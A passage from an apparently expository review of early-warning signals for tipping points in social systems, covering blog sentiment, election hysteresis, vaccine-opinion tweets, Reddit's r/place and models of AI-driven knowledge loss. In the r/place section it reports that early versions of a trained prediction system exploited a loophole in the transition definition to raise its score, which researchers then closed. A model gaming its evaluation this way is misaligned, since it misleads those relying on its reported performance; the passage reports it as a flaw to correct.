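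Global Tipping Points' *Early warning signals in social-ecological systems* (2023) cites these hashtags as a cautionary example because an analyst might mistake high autocorrelation in tweets for a warning when an approaching holiday explains it. The same doubt applies to planned protests. In *Signs of criticality in social explosions*, Beiró, Chung and colleagues (2023) studied hashtags around four demonstrations in Argentina, Spain and France. They found that use was mostly more concentrated in a few hashtags on protest days than just before, and they interpret this as a sign that the system was near a critical point. However, they chose their time windows knowing when the protests took place, and organisers usually announce a march in advance. In the Spanish case, the change also reversed direction when they compared periods with equal numbers of hashtags instead of periods of equal length.

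### Two events in a set of blogs

Slater (2012), of the US research organisation MITRE, looked for warnings of unscheduled events in *Early Warning Signals of Tipping-Points in Blog Posts*. He analysed 11,417 posts from 102 blogs over 700 days, but does not name the place because the data were sensitive. For each day he calculated the percentage of words that expressed positive or negative sentiment. Subject experts identified two tipping points, on days 529 and 696, which Slater describes only as the kind of event that includes protests and uprisings.

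He combined three statistics into one score: lag-1 autocorrelation, skewness and the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). Much as in the nine-lake study, he counted a signal when the score moved more than two standard deviations from the running average. Since nobody knows the right window length, he tried 23 lengths before the first event, from 30 to 250 days, and recorded how many gave a signal.

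Negative sentiment gave a signal about five weeks before the first event and 12 days before the second. The number of posts gave no signal before the first event but gave one a few weeks before the second. Positive sentiment gave no useful signal before the first event, and before the second it spiked only on day 608, almost three months early. It had also peaked around days 180 and 250, close to events that Slater considers less significant.

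With three series, many window lengths and no fixed lead time, the method had many chances to succeed. If each series independently had a 30 per cent chance of giving a signal in the weeks before a random date, at least one of the three would do so 66 per cent of the time. There would be a signal before each of two random dates 43 per cent of the time. Slater himself reports false positives, including several in an artificial series he used to demonstrate the method.

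### One irreversible shift in American elections

*Critical Transitions in Public Opinion* (Chung, Chew and Lai, 2016) describes a model that predicts hysteresis. Some people in the model never change their party. The others sometimes adopt the view of most of their peers and sometimes choose according to how attractive each party is.

A simplified version shows how this produces a tipping point. Suppose that nobody has fixed views, and that people copy the majority of the whole population in 20 per cent of their decisions and choose party R with probability A in the rest. While R has the majority, its support is 0.2 + 0.8A, which stays above one half as long as A is greater than 0.375. When A falls just below that value, R loses its majority and its support drops from 50 to 30 per cent. Its support is now 0.8A, so R regains the majority only when A reaches 0.625.

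Chung and colleagues estimated the Republican Party's attractiveness from its average vote in 13 states that it won in every presidential election from 1980 to 2008. California voted Republican in the first three of those elections and switched in 1992. By 2000 the party had become attractive again, and its vote had recovered in Texas but not in California. They found the same loop in 17 other swing states.

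Hysteresis is one explanation for the loop in the California data, but a gradual change in who lived and voted there would produce the same loop without any tipping point. The model also has three adjustable numbers for each state and only eight elections to fit them to.

The researchers report that the president's approval ratings had high autocorrelation and a large standard deviation between March and October 1991, the year before the switch, and they take this as evidence of slowing down. But George H. W. Bush's approval had just peaked with victory in the Gulf War and was falling. A steady fall raises autocorrelation, just as steady growth does, unless the analyst removes the trend.

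The model's forecasts had mixed success. For 2012, its estimates of the Republican vote were off by an average of 2.7 percentage points per state, and it picked the right winner in every state except Virginia. For 2016, Chung and colleagues wrote that the Republicans could lose with 175 to 228 electoral votes if Barack Obama's approval rating stayed near 52 per cent. Donald Trump won with 304. They had noted that he could win with a higher average vote, but nothing in the model suggested that he would get one.

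One or two events can suggest that an indicator is worth testing further, but they show very little about how well it works. A method that detects only 40 per cent of shifts will still detect both of two shifts 16 per cent of the time. Slater and Chung and colleagues also chose their main cases because something had happened, so their results cannot be used to estimate a false-alarm rate. To estimate one, researchers needed a social system with many shifts and many quiet periods, which Reddit's r/place experiment later provided.

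### A tipping point in vaccine opinion

The early test closest to shared belief concerns the measles outbreak that began at Disneyland in California in late 2014. Pananos, Bury and colleagues (2017), in *Critical dynamics in population vaccinating behavior*, asked whether opinion about the measles-mumps-rubella (MMR) vaccine had been losing stability before it. Unlike Slater, they had a model of the mechanism. In the model, x is the share of people who favour vaccination, and everyone who favours it vaccinates:

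dx/dt = κ·x(1 − x)·(−ω + I + δ(2x − 1))

Here κ is the speed at which people learn from each other, I is the share of the population with measles, ω is the perceived risk of the vaccine relative to that of the disease, and δ is the strength of social norms. The term δ(2x − 1) is positive when most people favour vaccination and negative when most oppose it, so norms reinforce the more common opinion.

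To find the recovery rate, start with no measles and a very small share u of people who oppose the vaccine, so that x = 1 − u. Dropping the terms in u² and higher leaves

du/dt = −κ(δ − ω)·u

As long as norms outweigh the perceived risk, opponents change their minds at a rate of κ(δ − ω). This rate falls linearly as ω rises and reaches zero when ω equals δ, beyond which opposition grows. The level of support needed for opinion to recover also rises with ω. Without measles, opinion can recover only if support stays above x = (1 + ω/δ)/2, which is 60 per cent when ω is a fifth of δ and 90 per cent when ω is four fifths of δ.

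Two more equations track measles itself. Pananos and colleagues assume that one case would infect 16 people in a population without immunity, so an outbreak can grow once fewer than about 94 per cent are immune. They chose parameters for the worst case, in which crossing the threshold causes vaccination to fall from full coverage to none.

Outbreaks can push opinion back toward vaccination, since parents who see measles nearby fear the disease more and the vaccine less. A population may therefore approach the threshold, have a small outbreak and retreat. Pananos and colleagues predicted that the indicators would rise before such an outbreak and fall after it, a reversal they call "critical speeding up". They think California followed this path. MMR coverage among kindergarten children fell between 2010 and 2014, was 92.5 per cent in 2015 and rose by about two percentage points over the following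 year.

Bauch and Bhattacharyya (2012), in *Evolutionary Game Theory and Social Learning Can Determine How Vaccine Scares Unfold*, tested an earlier model of this kind on two vaccine scares in England and Wales. Vaccine coverage fell as low as 30 per cent for whooping cough in the 1970s and 80 per cent for MMR in the later scare.

### What the tweets showed

Pananos and colleagues collected tweets about measles and vaccines from March 2011 to October 2016. The smallest data set held 27,906 tweets with GPS coordinates in the United States, and three paid online workers judged whether each was for vaccines, against them or neither. The larger sets relied on the locations users entered in their profiles and held about 2 million tweets from the United States, including 273,454 from California. A machine-learning classifier sorted these tweets, and about 80 per cent of its anti-vaccine labels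 were correct.

The researchers counted tweets per day, removed the long-term trend and left out the very large peak from 22 January to 14 February 2015, when news of the outbreak spread. The table shows the direction of each indicator before the outbreak.

| Tweets | Indicator | US, GPS | US, profile location | California, profile location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-vaccine | Variance | rose | rose | rose |
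| Pro-vaccine | Lag-1 autocorrelation | rose | did not rise | rose |
| Pro-vaccine | Coefficient of variation | did not rise | rose | rose |
| Anti-vaccine | Variance | rose | rose | rose |
| Anti-vaccine | Lag-1 autocorrelation | rose | did not rise | did not rise |
| Anti-vaccine | Coefficient of variation | mostly fell | mostly fell | mostly fell |

Pro-vaccine tweets from California fit the prediction best. All three indicators rose for several years before the outbreak and fell afterwards. Variance behaved as predicted in every data set, but autocorrelation rose in only three of the six cases. An earlier thesis by Pananos (2016) reported a significant rise in the autocorrelation of anti-vaccine tweets, but the later paper found such a rise only in the GPS data. That set contains 2,136 anti-vaccine tweets over 2,048 days, or about one a day.

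The researchers were surprised that the coefficient of variation in anti-vaccine tweets fell, but the model reproduces this. As the threshold approaches, the average number of opponents grows from a very small value, and dividing by this larger average lowers the coefficient. Approaching a tipping point can therefore raise the coefficient for one side of a debate and lower it for the other.

Google searches for "measles" and "MMR" generally showed the same rise and fall, more strongly in California than nationally. Search counts do not show what people think of vaccines, so Pananos and colleagues had to assume that people search more when opinion is divided. Google supplied daily figures for only three months at a time, so the researchers joined many short series and rescaled them with weekly data.

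### How much the vaccine study can bear

Pananos and colleagues compared California with the United States as a whole, which includes California and followed the same news, so they had no undisturbed control like the neighbouring Paul Lake in the Michigan experiment. A better comparison would have been a state with steady vaccine coverage and no outbreak. If tweets from that state had also become more variable up to 2015, something other than vaccine opinion in California must have been responsible.

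Changes in public attention are an obvious alternative explanation for the rise and fall in the indicators. The model describes the share of people who favour vaccines, but the researchers counted tweets, and the number of tweets depends on how much people are talking about vaccines. According to *Agent Based Model of Anti-Vaccination Movements* (2021), many studies have found that online activity about vaccines comes in bursts separated by long quiet periods. A single burst raises the variance for as long as it stays in the window used to calculate it. Pananos and colleagues reply that growth in the number of Twitter users could not explain the fall in the indicators after the outbreak. That answers the objection about user numbers well, but a wave of media interest that builds and fades would produce both the rise and the fall.

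The difference in timescale between the model and the tweets is harder to explain. With the researchers' parameter values, the recovery rate at the start of the simulation is 0.4 a year, so a disturbance takes two and a half years to shrink to 37 per cent of its size. They simulated 100 years and used 20-year windows, whereas the tweets cover less than six years. If opinion recovers that slowly, weekly counts should show the slowing at least as well as daily ones. In weekly counts of pro-vaccine tweets, the variance still rose and fell, but the autocorrelation showed no trend or declined before the outbreak. The researchers suggest that memory on social media is too short for weekly data to capture, since a typical news item lasts less than a day. If so, the daily autocorrelation probably reflects the news cycle rather than the slow change in opinion that the model describes.

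Even in the model, only 63 to 67 per cent of simulated runs showed a rise and then a fall in a given indicator for pro-vaccine opinion. If an indicator is equally likely to rise or fall in each period, it would show this pattern by chance about 25 per cent of the time with no transition approaching. The pattern in one indicator is therefore only about 2.6 times as likely near a tipping point as away from one. An analyst who had put the chance of an approaching tipping point at 20 per cent should raise it to about 40 per cent after seeing the pattern. Agreement among several indicators adds less evidence than it seems to, because they come from the same tweets.

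Pananos and colleagues got similar results with different window lengths, and the indicators stayed flat around simulated outbreaks far from the threshold. They also say that their results cannot establish causality. Moreover, California never tipped. The researchers take its recovery as a sign that the population had come close and pulled back, but the data would look much the same if it had never been close. England and Wales, where whooping cough vaccination did collapse after a scare, would have been a more decisive test, but that happened decades before Twitter.

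### Later tests

Later researchers have mostly worked with simulations, and many have since lost easy access to Twitter data. Phillips, Anand and Bauch (2020), in *Spatial early warning signals of social and epidemiological tipping points*, tested indicators that measure how much neighbours in a simulated social network agree about vaccines. This fills a gap in the 2017 model, which ignored the clusters of unvaccinated people that had appeared in California. A review by Farahbakhsh, Bauch and Anand, *Tipping points in coupled human-environment system models*, still describes digital social data as a significant opportunity for finding such signals.

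The most direct later test, *Early-warning signals for infectious diseases with a social-media compartment* (Olajide, Lutscher and Smith?, 2026), had less encouraging results. It simulated a disease that slowly becomes able to spread, along with the posts people write about it, generating 300 series for each of three types of random noise, at several strengths for two of them. It then tested whether variance and autocorrelation could predict the jump in cases, scoring them by the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Variance in reported cases scored close to 1 when the noise grew with the number of cases. Neither indicator scored above about 0.62 in the posts, and most scores were only slightly above 0.5. Restricting posts to patients who had reported their illness made little difference.

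Cases jump some time after the disease crosses its threshold, but Olajide and colleagues counted any rise in an indicator before the threshold as a false alarm. Critical slowing down should make indicators rise before the threshold, so this scoring could penalise an indicator for working properly. That does not seem to have decided the result for social media. In the raw counts, the indicators calculated from posts rose before the threshold in 46 to 56 per cent of series, about what chance would give.

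Other simulations suggest the opposite. In models of fisheries, forests and other shared resources, only the social data gave reliable warnings, according to *Early warning signals*, a companion section of the 2023 Global Tipping Points report. But those social data, such as the share of people who support conservation, are part of the feedback that tips the system, whereas the posts in the disease simulation are a by-product with no effect on how the disease spreads. Vaccine tweets fall in between, because they express the opinion that may be losing stability, but their number also depends on the day's news.

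## Reddit's r/place: thousands of sudden changes with counted errors

*Interpretable Early Warnings using Machine Learning in an Online Game-experiment* (Falmagne, Stephenson and Levin, 2025) tested early-warning indicators on r/place, a game on the discussion site Reddit in which millions of people draw on a shared canvas. Players fight over the space, so one picture can replace another within minutes. Reddit has published every pixel change, so the researchers could count how many warnings came before a sudden change and how many were false alarms.

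### A canvas that anyone can overwrite

Reddit first ran the game in 2017 and set no goal. The announcement ended, "Individually you can create something. Together you can create something more" (quoted in Müller and Winters, 2018, *Compression in cultural evolution*). A player changes the colour of one pixel and must then wait, usually five minutes, before changing another. One person would need about a week to fill a picture of 2,000 pixels, while 200 people could do it in under an hour. Players therefore organise in groups, often on Reddit or the chat service Discord, to draw a flag or a film poster and to repair it when others paint over it.

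Falmagne and colleagues worked mainly with the 2022 game, in which 10.4 million people made 160 million changes over three and a half days as the canvas grew from 1 million to 4 million pixels. They identified the pictures, which they call compositions, using a volunteer-made atlas listing the borders and the start and end times of about 10,900 of them. Some groups had lost one spot and rebuilt in another, and counting each location separately raised the number to 14,160. After exclusions, 6,289 compositions had usable data.

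### What counts as a transition

The researchers built a reference image from the colour each pixel had held longest over the previous three hours. This is roughly what a player would think of as the normal picture. The state variable is the share of pixels that differ from the reference image. A transition occurs when this share exceeds 35 per cent and is more than six times its average over the previous three hours.

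This definition covers only abrupt change. Suppose players repaint a picture at a steady pace over two days, changing each pixel once. A new colour becomes the reference once it has held for more than half of the three-hour window, so only about 3 per cent of the picture differs from the reference at any moment. The whole picture changes without a transition. Falmagne and colleagues deliberately left out gradual change because otherwise almost any evolving picture would qualify. They do count an attack that defenders later repair, so not every transition leads to a lasting new state.

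The sixfold condition also could let a learning program improve its score without detecting any loss of stability. A messy picture that differs from its reference by 20 per cent on average can never reach six times that level, so the program could simply learn that messy pictures never have transitions. Early versions of the researchers' system did exploit the calm that the definition requires. The researchers therefore kept only readings that followed three calm hours, with an average difference below about 6 per cent. This removed a third of the data.

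They also excluded transitions from a patchwork of older pictures into a single new one. The atlas marks out such an area only because a picture later appeared there, so nobody monitoring the canvas live would have known to watch it. Including these transitions raised the system's scores substantially.

Such choices can change an error rate a great deal. Falmagne, Stephenson and Levin reported in a conference abstract, *Learning about early warning signals and the structure of collaborations*, that they caught half of the transitions due within 20 minutes with 0.5 per cent false positives. Falmagne and Stephenson (2024) gave 0.6 per cent in *Interpretable Early Warning Signals in Large Human Groups*. The 2026 journal version of the study gives 3.6 per cent, six times the 2024 figure. The researchers do not say how much of the increase comes from closing the loophole.

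### Variance and autocorrelation for a picture

The standard indicators need a single number that fluctuates around an equilibrium, but a picture has thousands of pixels in up to 32 colours, so Falmagne and colleagues had to invent equivalents. For variance, they took the share of pixels that changed from one five-minute step to the next, squared it and averaged the result over ten steps. The usual formula for autocorrelation does not apply because colours have no order, so a deviation has no direction. Instead, they measured how far a pixel's less common colours in one step matched those in the step before. The return rate, which carried over most directly, was the share of attacked pixels that went back to the reference colour within one step.

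Each indicator gave a warning when either its value or its trend crossed a threshold. Kendall's tau measured the trend over the last ten readings, which is a very small sample. Even if the readings were independent and had no trend, tau would have a standard deviation of about 0.25. These readings overlap, which makes chance trends even larger. Dakos and colleagues used windows of 485 points in the grazing simulation described earlier.

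The competing system predicts how long a composition has until its next transition. It uses gradient-boosted decision trees, a machine-learning method that builds small trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the trees before it. The system has 160 trees, trained on 1.53 million five-minute readings. Its 175 inputs, or features, come from 24 variables. Nineteen of these are averaged over successive parts of the previous seven hours, including the three standard indicators, the share of changes that are attacks, the number of active players and the share of newcomers. The other five describe the composition itself, such as its size, age and location.

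The researchers trained it on compositions that made up 80 per cent of the readings and tested it on the rest. They kept all the readings from one composition together, so the system was never tested on a composition it had been trained on. They tuned some settings loosely on the test data, but drew a new random split late in the work to limit the bias.

### How many transitions the system caught

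The system gave a warning on half of the five-minute readings from the last 20 minutes before a transition. It also gave a warning on 3.6 per cent of all other readings, which is its false-alarm rate. Only 0.3 per cent of readings come from those last 20 minutes, so most warnings are false. The 0.3 per cent figure also implies that the 2022 data contain roughly a thousand usable transitions.

The area under the ROC curve was 0.835 for transitions due within 20 minutes and 0.698 for those due within six hours. A score of 0.835 means that if one reading is picked at random from the last 20 minutes before a transition and another from the rest, the system gives the first a shorter predicted time to transition in 83.5 per cent of cases.

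Variance did best among the standard indicators, but the trained system beat it by a wide margin at every range. Falmagne and colleagues plot the curves for variance but do not state the areas under them. The comparison shows which method is more useful on this canvas, but it is weaker evidence about critical slowing down, because the trained system also used seven hours of history and the size, age and location of each picture. Training a system the same way on only the three standard indicators would show how much of the advantage comes from this extra information.

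The theory may also not apply to many of the transitions. Falmagne and colleagues did not test for hysteresis or a gradually changing driver, whereas O'Brien and colleagues had tried to do so for lakes. They say the transitions in r/place could be of any type, including those caused by sudden shocks or by drivers that rise too fast. The theory does not predict a warning before those types, but a platform that wants warnings would usually not know which type it faces either.

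The predicted times show how quickly the information runs out.

| Actual time until the transition | Most common prediction |
|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| 3 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes |
| 6 hours | 3 hours 22 minutes |
| No transition coming | 3 hours 56 minutes |

When the system finds no clear sign either way, it predicts a change in three to four hours. Its typical prediction when a change is six hours away differs by only 34 minutes from its typical prediction when no change ever comes.

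### Transitions that gave no warning

The system can get a high overall score by detecting when a picture is about to fall or by identifying which kinds of picture tend to fall. If simple pictures are easier targets, predicting short times for all of them improves the overall score, even if the system can't detect when a particular one is about to fall.

To isolate timing, the researchers calculated a separate ROC area for each of 139 transitions in the test data, comparing readings shortly before the transition with earlier readings from the same composition. At the 20-minute range, the area was above 0.8 for 44 per cent of transitions, but 0.5 or lower, no better than chance, for 27 per cent. At one hour, only 27 per cent were above 0.8 and 41 per cent were no better than chance, which is not much of an improvement on the roughly 50 per cent expected from guessing. With 139 cases, each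 of these percentages is uncertain by about eight points either way.

The researchers also added measures of spatial patterns, such as whether changes clustered in one part of a picture, but performance stayed the same or fell slightly. They suspect that some transitions are inherently unpredictable because they depend on human decisions. Players often plan attacks on Discord or during live video streams, and the pixel record contains no trace of these plans until the first pixels change.

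They also tried a version closer to how someone would use the system in practice, with a pause after each warning. It gave more credit to earlier warnings if they fell within the chosen range. Performance dropped, but the 20-minute warnings still had significant predictive power.

The researchers trained the system on all the 2022 data and tested it on the 2023 game, in which 8.6 million people made 134 million changes. Performance fell only slightly, even though the 2023 game lasted longer, its canvas expanded differently, and automated accounts were more active. This is good evidence that the system had not just learned quirks specific to the 2022 event. Still, people were playing nearly the same game on the same site, so the result does not show that the system would work on another kind of platform.

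### Slowing down and speeding up

Falmagne and colleagues used SHAP values, which estimate how much each feature raised or lowered a given prediction, to examine what the system had learned. They grouped the patterns into 12 behaviours that the system associates with an approaching transition. A picture was at greater risk if it was simple, had a turbulent past or was being changed in ways that looked uncoordinated. It was safer if attacked pixels often stayed in their new colours, which the researchers read as a sign that the community was developing its own picture. Unusually high past activity could indicate risk, and so could unusually low activity, because a neglected picture is an easy target.

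Two of the system's warning signs seem to contradict each other. Very close to a transition, it relied on intense activity and attackers outnumbering defenders, which the researchers interpret as critical slowing down. But it also responded to strong defence in the recent past, particularly 30 to 60 minutes earlier, when attacked pixels were returning to their old colours faster than usual. The researchers call this critical speeding up. A composition could show either pattern, both or neither.

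Rising activity is only indirect evidence of slowing down, because a heavier attack would raise it even if defenders repaired every pixel as quickly as before. Falling return rates would be more direct evidence.

Part of the speeding up was an artefact. A picture has to be calm before it can have a transition, and low activity can look like fast recovery. The researchers repeated the analysis using each whole number from one to six in place of the sixfold condition. The latest readings showed a strong speeding-up signal only under the stricter conditions, so they discarded it. The signal from 30 to 60 minutes earlier remained, but they describe it as mild. SHAP values also reflect what the system learned from the data, which may not be what caused the transitions.

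Boettiger, Ross and Hastings warned in their 2013 review, *Early warning signals*, that a positive sign in one system can be a negative sign in another. On the r/place canvas, opposite signs occur within the same system.

### A model that produces both signals

Falmagne and colleagues built a toy model to show how this could happen. Let f be the share of a picture that differs from the version its community wants, and let n be the number of people defending it:

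df/dt = −r·n·f/(f + f_m) + A(1 − f^β)

dn/dt = R(f − f^α) − L·n/(n + n_0)

In the first equation, each defender repairs the picture at a rate r, but makes little effort when f is below a small level f_m. Attackers damage it at a rate A, slowing down only when little of the original is left. In the second equation, damage attracts defenders at a rate R, but recruitment falls toward zero as the picture nears total loss, because people give up. In the last term, defenders leave at up to L a minute, except for a loyal core whose size is set by n_0. The ratio R/L measures the strength of the defence.

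The researchers set α = 4, β = 10, r = 0.0001, f_m = 0.01, n_0 = 10 and L = 20, with time in minutes. The table shows steady states calculated from these values for three combinations of attack and defence. The return rate is the speed at which a small extra disturbance begins to shrink.

| Situation | Attack rate A | Defence strength R/L | Defenders | Share of picture damaged | Initial return rate per hour |
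|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.0009 | 5 | 10 | 10% | 0.05 |
| Weaker defence | 0.0009 | 1.5 | 9 | 33% | 0.005 |
| Stronger attack, built up slowly | 0.1 | 5 | about 1,050 | 20% | 1.4 |

If the defence weakens slowly, the return rate falls to about a tenth of its starting value, which is the usual slowing down before a bifurcation. As R/L falls further, the steady state moves quickly towards complete loss. Falmagne and colleagues describe this shift as steep but continuous, so it differs from the catastrophic jump in the grazing model.

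If the attack grows slowly instead, the damage recruits more defenders and the picture survives. With about a hundred times as many defenders, a small disturbance starts to shrink nearly 30 times faster. (With these values the defenders then overshoot, so full recovery is not quicker. The speeding up is in the immediate response.)

If A jumps suddenly from 0.0009 to 0.016, the damage reaches about a third of the picture before enough defenders arrive to push it back. If A jumps to 0.1 instead, more than 90 per cent of the picture is gone after ten minutes. By then fewer than 200 of the 1,050 defenders needed have gathered, and they start to leave. The picture can survive the same attack rate when it builds up slowly, so this is rate-induced tipping. The return rate rises before the tipping because defenders are joining.

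In the rate-induced case, even whether the variance rises or falls depends on how an analyst measures it. Variance around a short-term average falls as recovery speeds up, but variance around the undamaged picture can rise because f is moving away from zero. An analyst could therefore read the same data as a sign that the picture is becoming more stable or less stable.

The researchers chose the recruitment term to produce speeding up, so the model shows that the mechanism is possible, but not that it caused the pattern on the canvas. The same mechanism could plausibly mislead someone monitoring a platform. If a flood of AI-written falsehoods brought volunteer fact-checkers back to work and they corrected false claims faster each week, an analyst who watched only for slower correction would see an improvement until the volunteers were overwhelmed.

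### From pictures to shared knowledge

Falmagne and colleagues suggest their approach could work on other community-driven platforms with large, dense datasets. It is much less certain how far the approach could help with a decline in collective knowledge.

Anyone can see the state of an r/place picture, and a computer can compare it with the version from an hour ago, but researchers have not agreed on what to measure to describe the state of public discourse. The game also has no equivalent of truth. Players defending a picture try to keep it as it was, whereas a community that reasons well together sometimes has to abandon what it believed. A measure that treats every departure from the recent consensus as an attack would count successful corrections as damage.

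The events in the game are equally clear because a fixed rule dates each transition to within minutes. The researchers could also rerun the analysis with other thresholds to see whether the results changed. A slow decline has no such date. If the share of false claims that get corrected fell by one percentage point a month for three years, the decline, like the picture repainted over two days, would never count as a transition under the r/place definition.

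The r/place record contains every change, with an anonymous code for the account that made it, though one person could use several accounts. Researchers who study discourse usually see public posts but not the private conversations, including those with chatbots, in which people form or change their views. The r/place results suggest that this gap matters, because the system missed many transitions even with a complete record of moves on the canvas.

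The warning time is also short. Twenty minutes is about 0.4 per cent of the three and a half days that the 2022 game lasted. The same fraction of a ten-year decline would be about two weeks, too little time to rebuild a community of experts or editors.

Real conversations can supply clear events to predict if researchers pick a narrow enough question. *UAlbany, Rutgers Researchers Develop Early-Warning Model to Predict Toxic Social Media Storms* (Bump, 2026) describes a system that uses the first ten comments in a Reddit or Instagram thread to predict whether the thread will turn toxic. Threads are plentiful, and researchers soon learn how each one ended. These threads are closer to public discourse than a drawing game is, but the system still forecasts a short event, and a community could lose its ability to correct errors while its discussions remained polite.

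A more basic limitation of trained systems is that they need examples. The r/place system learned from roughly a thousand transitions. An analyst might assemble a similar collection from online forums that lost their contributors, but forums that failed before chatbots existed may have failed for other reasons. No such collection exists for whole societies whose shared knowledge declined because of AI. The standard indicators appealed to researchers partly because they needed no such examples, but they did much worse than the trained system on r/place.

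## Four models of AI-driven knowledge loss and the warning each would give

An analyst who applies the standard indicators to public discourse has no past examples to learn from, and so needs another reason to expect a warning. A formal model can provide one, because its equations determine whether a threshold exists and whether recovery slows as the system approaches it.

Researchers published the four models below in 2025 and 2026. All four describe a similar process in which people come to depend on AI, and a feedback loop between people and AI then damages their shared knowledge. Each model can be tested by slightly disturbing a steady state and calculating how much of the disturbance remains one step later. If that fraction rises towards 1 as the driver changes, the system is recovering more slowly, a change the indicators could detect.

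### A stock of knowledge that can vanish

In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, a community tries to keep track of a common state that drifts over time, such as the medical knowledge that doctors need as diseases change. The state variable X is the community's stock of general knowledge. More exactly, it is the precision of the community's shared estimate: one divided by the variance of its error. In each period, people's learning adds an amount of precision E, and then drift with variance D makes some of the old knowledge obsolete:

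X(next) = 1 / (D + 1/(X + E))

If everyone stopped learning, E would be zero and 1/X would grow by D every period. However much people learn, X stays below 1/D, because nobody yet knows about the latest changes.

Private rewards determine how much people learn. A doctor who works through a difficult case mainly wants to treat that patient, and she gets no reward for what her colleagues learn from it. A larger stock of general medical knowledge makes understanding the patient more valuable to her, so it encourages effort. Accurate AI advice about the patient discourages effort, because it already gives her most of what she would learn from further work. In the model, if she starts with information of precision 1 about the case, AI advice of the same precision cuts the value of a little extra learning by 57 per cent.

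The cost of effort grows as effort raised to some exponent. The closer that exponent is to 1, the more sharply people change their effort when the reward changes. At an exponent of 1.25, a 10 per cent fall in the reward reduces effort by about a third.

In the baseline model, a knowledge stock of zero is always a steady state, because information about a patient is useless without any general medical knowledge. The cost exponent determines whether a community near that state recovers or collapses. When the stock, X, is small, keeping it constant takes effort proportional to X², so halving the stock cuts the effort needed to a quarter. With an exponent of 1.5, people choose an effort proportional to X, so halving the stock only halves their effort, and knowledge grows back. With an exponent of 1.2, they choose an effort proportional to X^2.5, so halving the stock cuts their effort to 18 per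 cent, less than the quarter needed, and knowledge keeps shrinking. The collapse state is stable when the exponent is below 1.25.

Below 1.25 there can also be a stable high-knowledge state, with an unstable state between it and zero. More accurate AI lowers the high state and raises the unstable one until they merge in a fold, as in the grazing example. Beyond that accuracy, every starting point leads to zero.

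### The slope of the map

The slope of the map from X to X(next) gives the fraction of a small disturbance that remains after one period. At a steady state it is

slope = (1 − DX)² · (1 + dE/dX)

The first factor reflects the knowledge that drift erases, and the second reflects the extra learning that a larger stock encourages. The slope is below 1 at the high state, so disturbances shrink there. It is above 1 at the unstable state, so they grow. When the two states merge, the slope must be exactly 1. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the map just touches the line X(next) = X at that point. The rate of recovery therefore falls to zero as AI accuracy approaches the threshold, an effect called critical slowing down.

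The table shows this for a cost exponent of 1.2 and a community of about 39,200 people. The model's other constants are set to 1, and general knowledge is assumed to have no value without knowledge of the particular case. AI accuracy means the precision of the AI's advice. The last column covers the community's errors about the common state.

| AI accuracy | Stock X | Slope | Periods for a disturbance to shrink to 37% | Lag-1 autocorrelation of errors |
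|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.9 | 0.20 |
| 0.145 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 2.3 | 0.40 |
| 0.190 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 4.0 | 0.50 |
| 0.223 | 0.40 | 0.88 | 8.1 | 0.60 |
| 0.243 | 0.30 | 0.96 | 28 | 0.70 |
| 0.247 | 0.24 | 1.00 | never | 0.76 |

Nobody can observe the stock directly, but anyone who could plot it would see the decline without measuring autocorrelation, because the stock loses 70 per cent of its value before the threshold. In the model, the stock also doesn't fluctuate, because the precision of the estimate depends on how much evidence people gather and not on what the evidence turns out to be. Variance and autocorrelation can't provide a warning without fluctuations, so testing them would require shocks that the model leaves out.

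An observer might instead track the community's errors on questions whose answers later become known. The equations imply that these errors have a variance of 1/X and a lag-1 autocorrelation of 1 − DX. Both rise as the threshold approaches, because a community that learns less takes longer to correct a mistake. But both depend only on the stock and the drift, so for a given drift, a stock of 0.24 gives the same values whether a fold is one step away or does not exist.

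The recovery rate has a similar weakness. With a cost exponent of 1.5 there is no fold, and more accurate AI shrinks the stock smoothly and reversibly. But the slope rises from about 0.16 at a stock of 0.8 to 0.90 at a stock of 0.1. Slowing recovery would therefore correctly indicate that knowledge is shrinking, but not whether an abrupt loss lies ahead.

"Abrupt" describes the long-run outcome, which jumps from a knowledge stock of 0.24 to zero when accuracy passes 0.247, but the fall itself is slow. With these values, withdrawing AI advice entirely restores the high state as long as the stock is still above about 0.009. Even if all learning stopped at the threshold, the stock would take about 100 periods to fall that far. Acemoglu and colleagues propose a remedy that relies on this opportunity to recover. They would suppress the advice until knowledge recovers, then permit it again with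 a cap on its accuracy. Each period is one cohort of decision-makers, but the model doesn't specify its length in years, so nobody can say how long the opportunity would last.

### Objections to the fold

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, complain that social-media posts presented this conditional result as a mathematical guarantee that AI will destroy human knowledge. Their main objection to the model itself is that its key quantity, the responsiveness of effort, has no empirical estimate. A fold requires effort to respond strongly to the private reward for learning, and professional standards or curiosity could keep people learning when that reward falls.

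Kallel and El Louadi also point out that people may spend the time they save on harder problems and share the solutions. They argue that the central mechanism would fail outright if people did this systematically. Existing workplace studies show that AI makes individuals more productive, but they don't measure what those individuals add to public knowledge, so they don't settle the matter.

Another disputed assumption is that all general knowledge is a by-product of people solving their own problems. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model leaves out experts whose main work is to maintain and pass on knowledge. Robbins compares them to grandmothers in human evolution, who worked to help their dependants survive. AI advice would not remove these experts' reason to contribute, so they would keep adding some knowledge even if novices stopped learning, and zero general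 knowledge would no longer be a steady state. Acemoglu and colleagues get the same result when they extend the model so that AI generates new knowledge, as it can in games and formal proofs, where a computer can check the answers.

A steady inflow can remove the fold as well as the zero, which makes the objection stronger than it first appears. In the worked example, an inflow equal to 0.07 per cent of the community's pre-AI contribution is enough to make the decline continuous, though still steep. With a cost exponent of 1.1, and a larger community so that the stock again starts at 0.8, the inflow has to be about 5 per cent. It is less clear whether the inflow would last. Experts retire, and work by the economist Enrique Ide, cited by both Acemoglu and colleagues and Robbins, suggests that automating entry-level tasks hampers the transfer of unwritten knowledge to the next generation.

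### Confidence that feeds on itself

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, ask when a population and a chatbot could talk each other into a false belief. In their model, N − 1 people and one chatbot estimate an unknown quantity. Each makes noisy measurements of its own. The people also listen to the chatbot, and the chatbot learns from all the people. The state variables are each participant's estimate and its confidence, and the confidence follows a simple rule:

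confidence(next) = confidence from own measurements + trust × confidence of those it listens to

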